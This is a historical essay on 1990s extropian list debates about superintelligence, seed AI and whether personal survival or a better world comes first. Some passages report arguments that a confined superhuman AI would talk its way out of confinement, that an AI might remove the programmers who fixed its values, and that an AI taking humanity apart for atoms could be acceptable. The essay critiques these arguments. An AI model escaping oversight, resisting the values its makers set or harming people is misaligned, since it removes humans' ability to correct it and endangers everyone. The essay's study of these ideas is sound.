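# Early transhumanist debates on surviving advanced AI, and whether survival or a better world comes first

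## The extropians and the dangers they argued about

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Extropianism was its first organised form and its most libertarian. In the 1990s a few hundred extropians, most of them American and most in touch only by email, discussed a future with machines far more intelligent than any person and devices built atom by atom. Nearly all of them wanted that future. Some also thought it could kill everyone, and they disagreed about whether, given that risk, what mattered most was their own survival, humanity's survival, or a morally better world that might have no humans in it.

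### The magazine, the Institute and the Principles

The extropian movement started as a magazine, *Extropy*. Max O'Connor, from Bristol, had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford before he moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he teamed up with Tom Bell, another graduate student. Bell coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and used it loosely to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. O'Connor renamed himself Max More, as a reminder always to improve, and Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several extropians, writes in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the magazine's first issue came out in the late summer of 1988 in 50 copies.

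An email list followed in 1991, and around the same time the Extropy Institute, a non-profit that ran conferences and a newsletter. Its officers disagree about when it began. *Extropy Institute* (More, 1998), an information sheet for prospective members, gives 1992, while *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006), the notice that closed the Institute down, gives 1990. The earlier document is probably more reliable. The Institute was small. When McClellan (1995) profiled it for the *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*, it had about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people following the list, and an office upstairs in More's apartment. At the end of 1999, *Extropy Institute needs you!* (More, 1999) counted almost 1,000 free electronic members but fewer paying ones than three years before, and the Institute was still paying interest on old debts.

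More set out the shared creed in a document that he kept revising. Early in the decade it had five principles, ending with "Spontaneous Order", the free-market idea that good social arrangements arise without anyone directing them. *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More, 1998), listed seven: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Under perpetual progress, More called for "an indefinite lifespan" and the removal of every political, biological and psychological limit on the individual. Under open society, he opposed authoritarian control and wanted power decentralised, partly because he thought no group of experts could understand and steer a society made up of people like themselves. He argued that many small voluntary experiments would therefore do better than one central plan.

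Max More wrote little about danger. Extropians favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but they would not hold back progress out of fear. He also distinguished practical optimism from faith, by which he meant confidence that some outside force (his examples were God, the State and extraterrestrials) will solve our problems. An extropian who accepted this distinction had grounds to distrust any plan to hand the future to a benevolent machine, though More's examples did not include a machine.

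The creed contained two conflicting ideas about who should survive. More wanted individuals to live indefinitely, but he also described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Someone who cared mainly about individuals would ask how to get through the transition alive, while someone who cared mainly about intelligence might not mind being replaced by it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who gave the keynote at the Institute's first conference in 1994, expressed the second view when the critic Mark Dery asked him what robots would do to society. Moravec answered that it hardly mattered what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but still found the remark hard to reconcile with the benevolent superman of More's essays. He considered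 this contradiction the movement's core weakness.

### The Singularity

Extropians took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four ways it might happen:

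- a computer becomes superhumanly intelligent;
- a large network, together with its users, "wakes up";
- the link between person and computer becomes so close that the pair counts as superhuman;
- biologists improve the human brain itself.

Minds better than ours can invent still better minds, and each round takes less time. Vinge credited the core of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion" set off by machines that design machines. Vinge called the event a singularity because our existing models of the future stop working there. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

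Vinge did not think anyone could prevent superhuman AI. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that a superhuman mind could be confined, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He didn't expect built-in rules to work either, since rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. If he was right, the outcome depends on how superhuman AI begins. He named human extinction as one possibility and suspected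 it was not the worst, given how people treat animals, but he also wrote that "we are the initiators" and still have the freedom to set the initial conditions.

The argument about competition is stronger than the argument about confinement. Vinge imagined the prisoner as a sped-up human mind with a human wish to escape, but he gave no argument that a machine would have that wish.

Vinge leaned towards what he called intelligence amplification, or IA, which meant making existing people smarter through better interfaces, networks and teamwork with computers. He expected this to be easier than building a separate artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans.

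On the list, people soon used the word "Singularity" more loosely. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, defined it first as the moment when technological progress is fastest, and then as a version of Vinge's idea. In this report it means the expected point at which minds smarter than humans exist and begin to drive further change. The FAQ also gave the most common guess for the date, about 2035, and supported it with a calculation. If the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that fire at most 1,000 times a second, it handles about 10^17 bits per second. A 1998 desktop chip managed about 1.9 × 10^10. For the cost of one engineer, an employer could buy a hundred such machines, which together would handle roughly 2 × 10^12 bits per second, about 50,000 times less than the brain. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, closing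 that gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. The calculation covers only hardware. It doesn't estimate how long people would need to write the software, which Vinge had expected to be tricky, with many false starts.

### Minds, machines and freezers

A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at practically every kind of thinking. List members usually wrote "SI", or else "Power", a word from Vinge's novels for a superintelligence whose abilities humans could not resist. Seed AI was the route to superintelligence that came to dominate the argument. In this approach, a programmer writes a moderately intelligent program that can alter its own code. The program makes itself a little smarter, uses the gain to find further improvements, and repeats the process until it is far more intelligent than its author.

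Molecular nanotechnology meant building machines with atomic precision. Drexler had popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and extropians expected it to produce robots small enough to enter a cell and repair it, computers millions of times denser and faster, and desktop factories that could, within hours, build almost anything, including copies of themselves. The FAQ's entry described the technology's arrival in ten years as conceivable and in 20 to 25 years as more likely.

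A self-replicating factory could also be used as a weapon. People on the list used "nanowar" to mean war fought with self-replicating molecular machines. "Grey goo" was the accidental version, in which uncontrolled replicators consume the biosphere. These were practical worries for anyone who expected nanotechnology within a couple of decades. They also mattered for AI, because if nanowar was likely to come first, a superintelligence might be as much a rescue as a threat. Moravec had made a general form of this argument in 1988, according to the timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012). He argued that even if AI could destroy us, we may have to hurry towards it to deal with other threats.

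Uploading means moving a human mind from the brain to a computer. One way is to scan the brain finely enough to model its network of neurons. Another is to replace the neurons with tiny computers a few at a time, so that the person never stops being conscious and no duplicate appears. Hibbert and colleagues estimated that an uploaded mind could run at hundreds to thousands of times the speed of a biological one. That made uploading a second way to reach superhuman intelligence, in which a particular person would become superintelligent.

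People who might die before any of this arrived could turn to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can repair and revive them. Its advocates, who did not claim that revival was certain, used a payoff table from the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle: someone who signs up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it does not, while someone who does not sign up is dead either way. The table leaves out the price, and its reasoning depends on civilisation surviving long enough for someone to revive the dead.

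List members had no common name for dangers on this scale. In their 1990s posts, they mostly wrote about particular threats, such as goo, war or a hostile Power. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" only in a 2002 paper, to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In his timeline, Muehlhauser applies the term retrospectively to Samuel Butler's 1863 warning about machines.

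### The people

More was in his thirties and president of the Institute for most of this period. As a student he had been the first person in Europe to sign up to be frozen by Alcor, the American cryonics company he later ran.

Nick Bostrom, a Swede in his twenties, was working on a doctorate in philosophy in London. He also helped found the World Transhumanist Association, a less libertarian group than More's.

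Eliezer Yudkowsky was nineteen in the spring of 1999. He had been a gifted child, but after seventh grade he developed a lack of energy from which he only partly recovered. Goertzel reports that this recovery came only when his parents let him run his own life, an experience Yudkowsky gave as one source of his libertarianism. He had no degree or post, and was publishing his design for a seed AI on the web piece by piece. In June 1999 he was signing his emails "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

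Robin Hanson had worked in physics and AI before he turned to economics. McClellan ranked him first among the magazine's thinkers because of his plan for a market where people could bet on disputed questions and his theories about how uploading would change the world. In 1998 Hanson ran an online discussion of Vinge's idea. Billy Brown and den Otter, who used only a surname, both argued at length about AI and survival. Their backgrounds are harder to establish because neither left much of a record outside the posts.

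*The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), a critical history by a sociologist on the movement's left, cites polls of list members from early that year. More than 80 per cent were male, more than half were under 30, and some 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. On average they expected the next breakthrough to "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, though 21 per cent expected no such event. Hughes reports that catastrophe came up on the list only occasionally, and that members generally dismissed it as easy to fix or acceptable given the rewards. Those who took it seriously were therefore arguing against the prevailing view.

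### What survives of the list

More (1996), in a reply about the list's history, recalled that Perry Metzger started it and soon handed it over. The list was private for its first five years, and members could not forward a post without its writer's permission, partly so that they could speak freely without their employers finding out. A public archive opened only in July 1996. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that the older posts would probably never be added because someone would have to get consent from "a ton of people" or take the blame for not asking. Yudkowsky (1999), in a post to the list, responded to news that nobody had kept the early posts by comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax and said that he had kept practically all of them himself. That copy has stayed private. Fragments occasionally appear elsewhere,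 such as the statistics that Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics*, forwarded to another mailing list, which counted 24 messages from 21 people in a quiet stretch of early summer.

The public part holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, written between 1996 and 2003. The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages, dated from 1996 to 2036 because some senders had their computer clocks set wrong. So a post's date needs checking against the posts around it.

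A few people wrote much of this. In a run of ten consecutive messages from December 1999, indexed in *extropians by date* (1999), Robert Bradbury wrote three and Robert Owen two, while others signed as Replicant00 and Spudboy100. The messages are quick replies, often written during heated arguments, by people who changed their minds from one year to the next. A post is therefore good evidence of what its writer thought that week, but weak evidence of what extropians in general thought. More did not want outsiders to take the list for the movement. In June 1999, he complained in *New horizons for the Extropians list* (More, 1999) that the list lacked the quality and civility he wanted for the Institute, and suggested shutting it down while he and others worked out what it was for.

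Some of the discussion had already moved to restricted lists. More (1998), in *Extropians list to become two lists*, announced a members-only forum for discussing ideas in depth and putting them into practice, and left arguments about basic values to the open list. Less than a year later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians*, launched a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Members were to treat its posts as semi-confidential. He barred discussion of ethics and of whether a given future is desirable in principle, and referred those arguments to the Extropians list. The open archive therefore contains more about the extropians' values than about their plans.

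## Yudkowsky's early case for superintelligence as soon as possible

Yudkowsky kept arguments about values off his Singularitarian list, but he had been making them for years on the open list and his website. In *Sites*, a post advertising two new web essays, Yudkowsky (1996) described one of them, *Staring into the Singularity*, as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The essay included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, thought people should pursue this goal until something smarter than people could discover the real meaning of life.

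Over the next three years, Yudkowsky defended the goal with two arguments. His practical argument was that a world with nuclear weapons, and soon nanotechnology, can't last, so people have to choose between destruction and a Singularity. His moral argument was that nobody knows what is objectively right, that a superintelligence could find out, and that creating one is therefore the best thing to do in the meantime. He thought the practical argument should persuade even someone who cared only about humanity.

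### An unstable world

In September 1998 den Otter objected that nobody could rely on surviving a Singularity. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't assume a 90 per cent chance of survival, but said people could behave as if they had that chance, because they had no better option. He wrote that the world was "dynamically unstable" and that positive feedbacks were making it more so. In his view it could settle into only two stable states, a Singularity or destruction by nuclear war or nanowar.

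Yudkowsky expected a Singularity to go beyond its makers' control. Max More had doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything drastically smarter, and *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) answered him by arguing about how far a seed AI could improve itself. In a simplified version of the argument, each unit of intelligence gained lets the AI make its code efficient enough to gain another k units. If k is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never passes 2, so the AI gets stuck. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the point where this starts the "Transcend Point". He guessed that a seed AI would stall somewhere below human level until it understood its own architecture, and would then quickly surpass humans. He also wrote more than once that More could be right. Humans all have roughly the same intelligence,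 which he said might mean that minds in general stall at that level, but he thought it more likely that humans stall because they can't rewire their own brains.

Paul Hughes, a list member and not the sociologist who wrote the movement's history, asked why a slower path was impossible. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that as technology advances, both destroying the world and starting a Singularity take fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. He argued that everyone would have a motive to cheat on an agreement to go slowly. A small trusted group couldn't seize the technology and hold it safely, because developing the tools would take so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Delay would remove none of the dangers and would only give people who could already blow up the world more time to do it.

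Yudkowsky worried most about nanotechnology. When Billy Brown asked why anyone should build a seed AI, he answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He wrote that if nuclear war didn't come in 2000, grey goo would follow a few years later, and that if he tried to slow nanotechnology down, Saddam Hussein would get it instead of Zyvex, an American company trying to develop it. He thought enhancing humans first would take too long, because the procedures would probably have to start in infancy to have much effect, so each round would take about ten years. He had also told den Otter that the first enhanced humans would build an AI anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

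The practical argument has weak points even on Yudkowsky's own terms. If a Singularity and destruction both become easier to bring about over time, delay makes both more likely, so he needed another reason to think destruction would come first. Grey goo was that reason, and he got its timing badly wrong. Nuclear war is a poor substitute. Yudkowsky conceded that one nuclear war could delay the Singularity by hundreds of years, but three days earlier he had told Bostrom that he didn't morally care when it came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. By that standard, a war that left survivors would matter little, and its aftermath wouldn't be a stable state either.

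How strong the case for hurrying still is depends on the yearly risk of destruction. At 10 per cent a year, the world would have had about a 5 per cent chance of lasting from December 1998 to December 2026. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had about a 75 per cent chance. The world's survival is therefore evidence against a risk as high as Yudkowsky feared, but hardly evidence against a smaller one.

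### Deriving a goal from nothing

Yudkowsky made the moral argument in a December 1998 thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" (the Borg are a *Star Trek* species that absorbs people into a collective mind). Hughes had said that he would choose survival over logic every time if forced to pick one. Yudkowsky replied that human goals serve evolution rather than the people who have them, and that someone who puts survival first is "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, answered that the origins of a goal produced by pure logic are just as arbitrary, because the logic also comes from an evolved brain.

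Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member, asked to see the logic. Yudkowsky set it out in three steps:

1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either no goal has any value or at least one does. If none does, it makes no difference what anyone chooses, so that possibility can't favour one choice over another. You can therefore act as if something has value, without having proved it and without knowing what it is.
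3. Add two factual claims: a superintelligence is the best means of finding out what has value, and it will then try to act on what it finds. Creating a superintelligence is therefore worthwhile, whatever the answer turns out to be.

The second step is arithmetically correct. Let p be the probability that something has value, and V(a) the value of option a in that case. If nothing has value, every option is worth 0, so the expected value of a is p × V(a). The same p multiplies every option's value, so it can't change their ranking. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave "life is meaningless" a moderate probability and then ignored it for this reason.

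He also stated two assumptions that he thought people needed before they could argue rationally about morality at all. He labelled them LA1, for "logical assumption", and RA1, for "rational assumption", and called the pair "Externalism":

- **LA1:** Questions of morality have real answers, which are unique, independent of the observer and external to our opinions.
- **RA1:** "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

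LA1 is the claim that morality is objective, meaning that moral truth holds whatever anyone wants. Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that if it is false, nothing makes him wrong to behave as if it were true. Dubrovsky pointed out that the right answer might differ between observers and still bind each of them, so a person could be wrong even if LA1 were false. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he should have written "opinion-independent". Dubrovsky also wondered whether discovering the meaning of life might itself be bad. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that whether life is good or bad, it is "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on it.

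Bostrom objected to RA1, arguing that people already know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Yudkowsky conceded that his argument fails if RA1 does. He said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but he would not claim to know even that such torture is wrong, only that it was "with at least 90% probability, not right". He also suggested that RA1 should have separated absolute knowledge from probable belief. That change would weaken his argument considerably, because if RA1 means only that nobody is certain, ordinary moral beliefs can still be very probable, and there's no obvious reason to discard them and start from a blank slate.

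The third step is the weakest. Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer, observed that any procedure for ranking actions could be a moral system, so there are infinitely many, and asked what singles out the objective one. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether an objective morality existed. He hoped it did, in the same way that he hoped there was an objective reality, and thought it would take a superintelligence to work this out.

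But Yudkowsky had also written, in a passage Dan Fabulich quoted back to him, that no experiment can test the value of a choice and that in this area "We have no perceptions". This admission damages his case, because intelligence helps people draw conclusions from evidence. If there is no evidence about what has value, a superintelligence has no better basis for judging it than we do. As Fabulich put it, "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." Yudkowsky suspected that the obstacle lay in the design of the human mind and that a different kind of mind might get past it. He may have been right, but the third step requires this to be probable, and he had shown only that it was conceivable.

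In January 1999, in reply to someone who doubted that "objective morality" meant anything, Yudkowsky proposed defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI". This definition makes whatever a superintelligence does right, so it gives no reason to trust one. He made a better suggestion in the same message, that superintelligences might all make the same choice, or at least all rule out some of the same ones. Agreement between minds of very different design would be some evidence of an objective morality.

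### Why he would not build in loyalty to humans

Bostrom suggested giving superintelligences strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that places great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He worried that a mind bright enough to recognise right and wrong could conclude that a value its programmers had fixed in it was mistaken. He did not want to be nearby when that happened, because the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict.

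Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could write down the value of preserving humans, because a programmer would have to define "human" for the AI. If the definition were too rigid, he wrote, people might spend billions of years screaming, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and he would prefer a quick death to that.

Both worries came from his view of how errors behave in a mind that keeps rewriting itself. He thought the errors would either cancel out as the mind improved, so that it reached the correct moral answers anyway, or build up, so that it grew more insane as it grew more intelligent. He gave "AI coercions" a 1 per cent chance of bringing humans to paradise where they would otherwise face extermination. Humans would also be enhancing themselves, so programmers would have to forbid that or coerce the humans too. He thought coercing the humans would lower the odds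 to one in ten thousand.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers. In February 1999 he distinguished "Arbitrary" goals from "Interim" goals. Programmers impose Arbitrary goals at start-up and protect them with special code. An AI reaches Interim goals from what it knows, and programmers protect them by explaining the reasons for them. By March his case for this design no longer depended on objective morality. He argued that goals spread throughout an AI's knowledge would reassemble themselves if its architecture changed, while commands held in a few places were hard to maintain. This is a good argument against crude commands, even if there are no moral truths. But it doesn't rule out loyalty to humans, which programmers could also spread through everything the AI knows and support with reasons.

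Brown agreed that no constraints imposed on a self-modifying mind would last, and concluded that nobody should build one. He proposed an AI that would have a single goal, stop running once it met that goal, and lack full self-awareness. It could rewrite other programs but not itself. Yudkowsky thought the missing features were too central to useful intelligence to leave out. His example was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from around 1980, which learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best and would "collapse in a heap" if it couldn't watch and improve itself.

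Yudkowsky also had a moral objection. Bostrom had written that, moral or not, people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of it would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death", and more certainly evil. He seems to have reasoned that building in loyalty to humans can only do harm, because if superintelligences ought to protect humans, they will work that out unaided, and if they ought not to, the loyalty makes them do wrong.

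That follows only if superintelligences act on the moral truths they discover. Yudkowsky knew this. He had told Bostrom that if morality doesn't bind them, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it", which nobody could do twice. His confidence is also hard to reconcile with RA1. Two days earlier he had declined to say he knew that torturing innocent people was wrong, yet now he was more certain that favouring humans was evil.

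### Whether moral uncertainty favours haste

Uncertainty about morality alone favours neither acting nor waiting, because someone who has no idea what is valuable can't tell whether the present world is worth keeping or a Singularity worth having. Yudkowsky argued for creating a superintelligence by adding the factual claim that it would find the right answer about what is valuable and follow it, and for doing so soon by adding that the world was unstable.

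A small calculation shows how much these additions matter. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence built today finds out what is right and does it. If its builders wait, the chance rises to r, but the world survives the wait only with probability s. If we count destruction as zero and, like Yudkowsky, ignore the date, waiting is better whenever s × r is greater than q. Suppose q is 50 per cent and the wait is ten years. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, the world has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to 56 per cent. At a 10 per cent yearly risk, the chance of surviving is only about 35 per cent, and even guaranteed success afterwards wouldn't justify the wait.

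Yudkowsky accepted the principle, telling Bostrom that "the tradeoff between time and probability is all in favor of probability". He was in a hurry because he thought no human could determine what went on inside a superintelligence. Waiting would therefore not improve the odds (r would be no higher than q), and any risk from waiting would favor going now. Bostrom thought people could use the time to take precautions, so the two disagreed about whether the builders' choices affect the outcome. Yudkowsky was inconsistent on this, because he also believed that badly chosen values could drive an AI insane and put people in hell. That implies careful design would improve the odds, and that taking some time for it would be worthwhile.

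### Extinction as an acceptable price

When he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky was sure that "the Powers will be ethical", and he took this to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, said he had got large parts of the earlier essay wrong. He still believed that Powers would be ethical, but no longer that ethics would stop them taking humans apart for spare atoms. They might do this even if humans posed no threat, because "simple efficiency may require it". He was now willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race. By December he was blunter, saying he had been happy with the old prediction until he admitted that he had no idea what "ethical" meant.

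He had come to distrust the earlier belief because it suited him. A good philosophy, he wrote, "is one that contradicts you". This is a reasonable guard against wishful thinking, but an unwelcome conclusion still needs evidence. In *Singularity Analysis* he had considered how humans might be left with a world after a Singularity. He thought it moderately probable that superintelligences would leave our universe for somewhere better. He gave a low probability to a pact under which they would reserve a quintillionth of their capacity for the species that made them, and to an archive that would preserve people's old selves as running programs.

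Several of his reasons for accepting extinction were attempts at consolation. Every earlier generation had died, humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and some generation would eventually have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction. He also asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", a value judgement that nothing in his three steps supports. In those steps superintelligence is only a means to an unknown end, but he also called the Singularity his "root supergoal" and often wrote as if he wanted it for its own sake. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos "is to become or create our successors". For the people concerned, becoming a successor is very different from being replaced by one. When Hughes asked whether he would rather have a higher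 intelligence that grew out of people or one imposed from outside, he answered that it made no difference to him as long as the intelligence existed.

Hughes was surer of his own awareness than of any reasoning about the Singularity, so he preferred a path to higher intelligence that kept that awareness over one that might destroy it. Yudkowsky had already told him that he was confusing certainty with value. Yudkowsky was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he preferred superintelligence. He put the probability that the Singularity is good at 98 per cent, and that human awareness is good at 40 per cent, assuming that anything is good at all.

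A 40 per cent chance that human awareness is good is a strong reason not to destroy it, even though Yudkowsky was right that certainty and value are different things. If awareness is neutral in the remaining 60 per cent of cases, destroying it is a loss on average. The loss disappears only if awareness is bad in many of those cases, and RA1 gives no reason to think so.

Yudkowsky set limits on what he would do himself. He told Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone. If he could go back and either cause or prevent the Cro-Magnons' extermination of the Neanderthals, he said, he wouldn't know which to choose and wouldn't decide unless he had to. He thought that any being short of a superintelligence should respect other people's wishes and could not justify its means by its ends. Yet he also denied all responsibility for what an ethical superintelligence might do, even if he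 had built it and correctly predicted its actions. These positions conflict, because someone who switches on a machine knowing that it will kill everyone has made that decision himself, even if he thinks he is deferring to the machine.

### The Singularitarian Principles

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky moved from arguing for superintelligence to planning how to bring it about. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus had coined the word "Singularitarian", which originally meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to someone who works to bring one about. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), published the same day, proposed an institution to pursue that goal. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the post that announced the plan, described using open-source AI to start an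 AI industry, with a target date of 2010. Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute that July, and much of the plan was soon obsolete.

Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* in April 2001, after he had begun to change his mind about designing an AI's goals, and they are more hopeful in tone than the 1998 posts. In the best outcome, which he called the Apotheosis, every human being grows endlessly in mind and character. He still allowed that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for atoms. He added that perhaps they would be right to do so, and that humans clever enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide.

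Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism required Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate most of humanity met. They didn't have to be altruists. They could be "in it for the godhood" if they believed godhood was open to everyone else, and they could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity if they expected it to exterminate them too. Someone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind was a "posthumanist" and didn't qualify. Yudkowsky also thought this hope was factually mistaken, because forces as large as the Singularity's would affect all humans alike, whoever set them off.

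## Den Otter's case for personal survival first

Den Otter was close to what Yudkowsky called a posthumanist. He needed to be among the first people to upload, though not necessarily the very first, and he wanted the Singularity to wait until he could take part in it. He argued about this with Yudkowsky, on and off, from September 1998 to March 2000. He was surprised that so many fierce individualists on the list seemed eager to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. In a post that Yudkowsky quoted in July 1999, one member who agreed with den Otter thought the two of them were in the minority.

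### Survival as the prime directive

Replying to *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, den Otter (1998) called it defeatist to accept that superintelligences might kill everyone. He thought people could still control the future if they became superintelligent first, by gradually uploading and augmenting themselves instead of building AIs.

Den Otter gave his reasons most plainly on 24 February 1999, in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)* (Den Otter, 1999). Billy Brown had objected to an FAQ's suggestion that people program posthumans with a fixed moral code, calling it mind control. Den Otter saw no moral problem, since parents do much the same to their children, but he doubted that it would work. He wanted the first superintelligences to be "us". He wrote that survival is "the prerequisite for _all_ other actions", so it should always be the "prime directive". He concluded that any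 philosophy that ranks something above personal survival "in an optimal state" is irrational by definition.

This argument is stronger for a transhumanist than for most people. Suppose an action is worth one extra year of good life to someone but has a 1 per cent chance of killing them. A person with 40 years left loses 0.4 years on average, so the action is worth taking. A person who could live another 10,000 years loses 100 years on average, so it is not. If technology can make lives that long, anyone who cares about their own future should avoid almost every risk of death they can, including the very large risk of building a mind that might kill everyone.

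Den Otter also answered Yudkowsky's argument from moral uncertainty. He wrote in March 1999 that trying to live is always a good decision, if only because it "buys you time" to work out questions such as whether morality is objective. This policy is sensible for someone who is really unsure, but he added that if objective morality required him to die, it could "kiss my ass", so he had already decided to reject that answer.

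Yudkowsky objected to the prime directive. By den Otter's standards, he wrote, Newton should have given up physics for alchemy or theology, which people then considered the most likely routes to immortality. By the same standards, Gilgamesh, the king in the Mesopotamian epic who searches for eternal life, behaved more ethically than Socrates, who accepted execution. Den Otter replied that he meant his philosophy for the twentieth century onwards, because earlier people had no means of saving themselves. He thought Newton would probably still have done good science, aimed at life extension. He found the comparison with Gilgamesh strange and asked what it meant.

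The reply about Newton doesn't fully work. Physics did far more for medicine than alchemy did, and nobody in the seventeenth century could have known this. Someone who aims directly at survival may therefore do worse at it than someone who follows their curiosity. Limiting the philosophy to modern times doesn't solve this problem, because people in 1999 didn't know which research would lengthen their lives either.

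Mike Lorrey (1999), another member, objected to the ranking itself. He thought living a million years without learning or changing would not be extropic. His prime directive was each individual's freedom to learn, experience and change, and he quoted the American general John Stark's "Live Free or Die". Yudkowsky's view was even further from den Otter's. In a message Lorrey had quoted the day before, Yudkowsky said he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because it was an artefact of evolution.

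In March 2000 den Otter described caring about one's survival and freedom as a core tenet of transhumanism and extropianism. This was only partly right, because Max More had called for an indefinite lifespan as one part of perpetual progress, a view that fits Lorrey's position at least as well as den Otter's.

### Why no other Power was acceptable

Den Otter regarded nanotechnology and uploading as tools, but a superhuman AI would have a mind of its own. That made it unpredictable and therefore, he wrote, bad technology for anyone trying to overcome human limits. He compared it to a genie that could grant a thousand wishes or send you to Hell. He would switch one on only if he had nothing left to lose, for example if grey goo were eating the planet and no one could stop it, or if the last survivors were in a space station with failing life support.

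Den Otter did not trust uploaded humans any more than AIs. In March 1999 he called any Power "which isn't you" an unacceptable threat, because it would have you completely at its mercy, as God would if he existed. He would rather have no Singularity than one that left him in that position. He wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

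Lorrey suggested screening the first uploads with lie detectors and making them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only bad liars and the openly unstable. He wrote that even the most benevolent person might turn into a genocidal Power, and asked whether Lorrey would bet his life that this wouldn't happen.

While people still die of old age, delaying superintelligence means more deaths. In September 1998 den Otter called mortality the only rational reason to hurry, and said there would be much less of a rush if science could overcome it without a superintelligence. He also valued the extra time for its own sake. When Yudkowsky asked whether it mattered if an outcome came in ten years or twenty, den Otter answered that if death was the most likely outcome, another decade was "better than nothing". He told Yudkowsky that stopping him from writing an AI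 "wouldn't be all that hard, if I really wanted to", and added a winking face. Yudkowsky replied that a bullet would gain only a few years.

Yudkowsky thought that refusing to accept any other Power was self-defeating. If each person can tolerate only a Singularity in which they alone become a Power, he wrote, everyone will sabotage everyone else, creating a "snake-pit". He also asked why he should help den Otter reach safety if only den Otter was going to transcend. Den Otter responded by proposing a group that would transcend together. But in a group of 600, each member would have 599 other Powers to worry about. Den Otter must therefore have been willing to accept other Powers as long as none had a head start on him, which is a more workable principle than the one he stated.

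In March 2000, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to den Otter that a single AI, the Sysop, should instead act as an operating system for the world. It would let den Otter upload and upgrade himself but stop him from harming anyone else. Den Otter thought this better than nothing, but objected that the Sysop could change its mind at any time, and asked "Who monitors the Sysop?" He said list members would be outraged if a government proposed chip implants that corrected people's behaviour, and he didn't see why greater intelligence made the same coercion acceptable.

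Yudkowsky replied that den Otter simply didn't want to be at anyone's mercy, and would choose to be "in the driver's seat" even if it killed him. Den Otter answered "Damn right" to the first part. But someone who puts survival strictly first should accept a master if that makes them more likely to survive. Den Otter also valued independence, and much of his case against AI depended on it.

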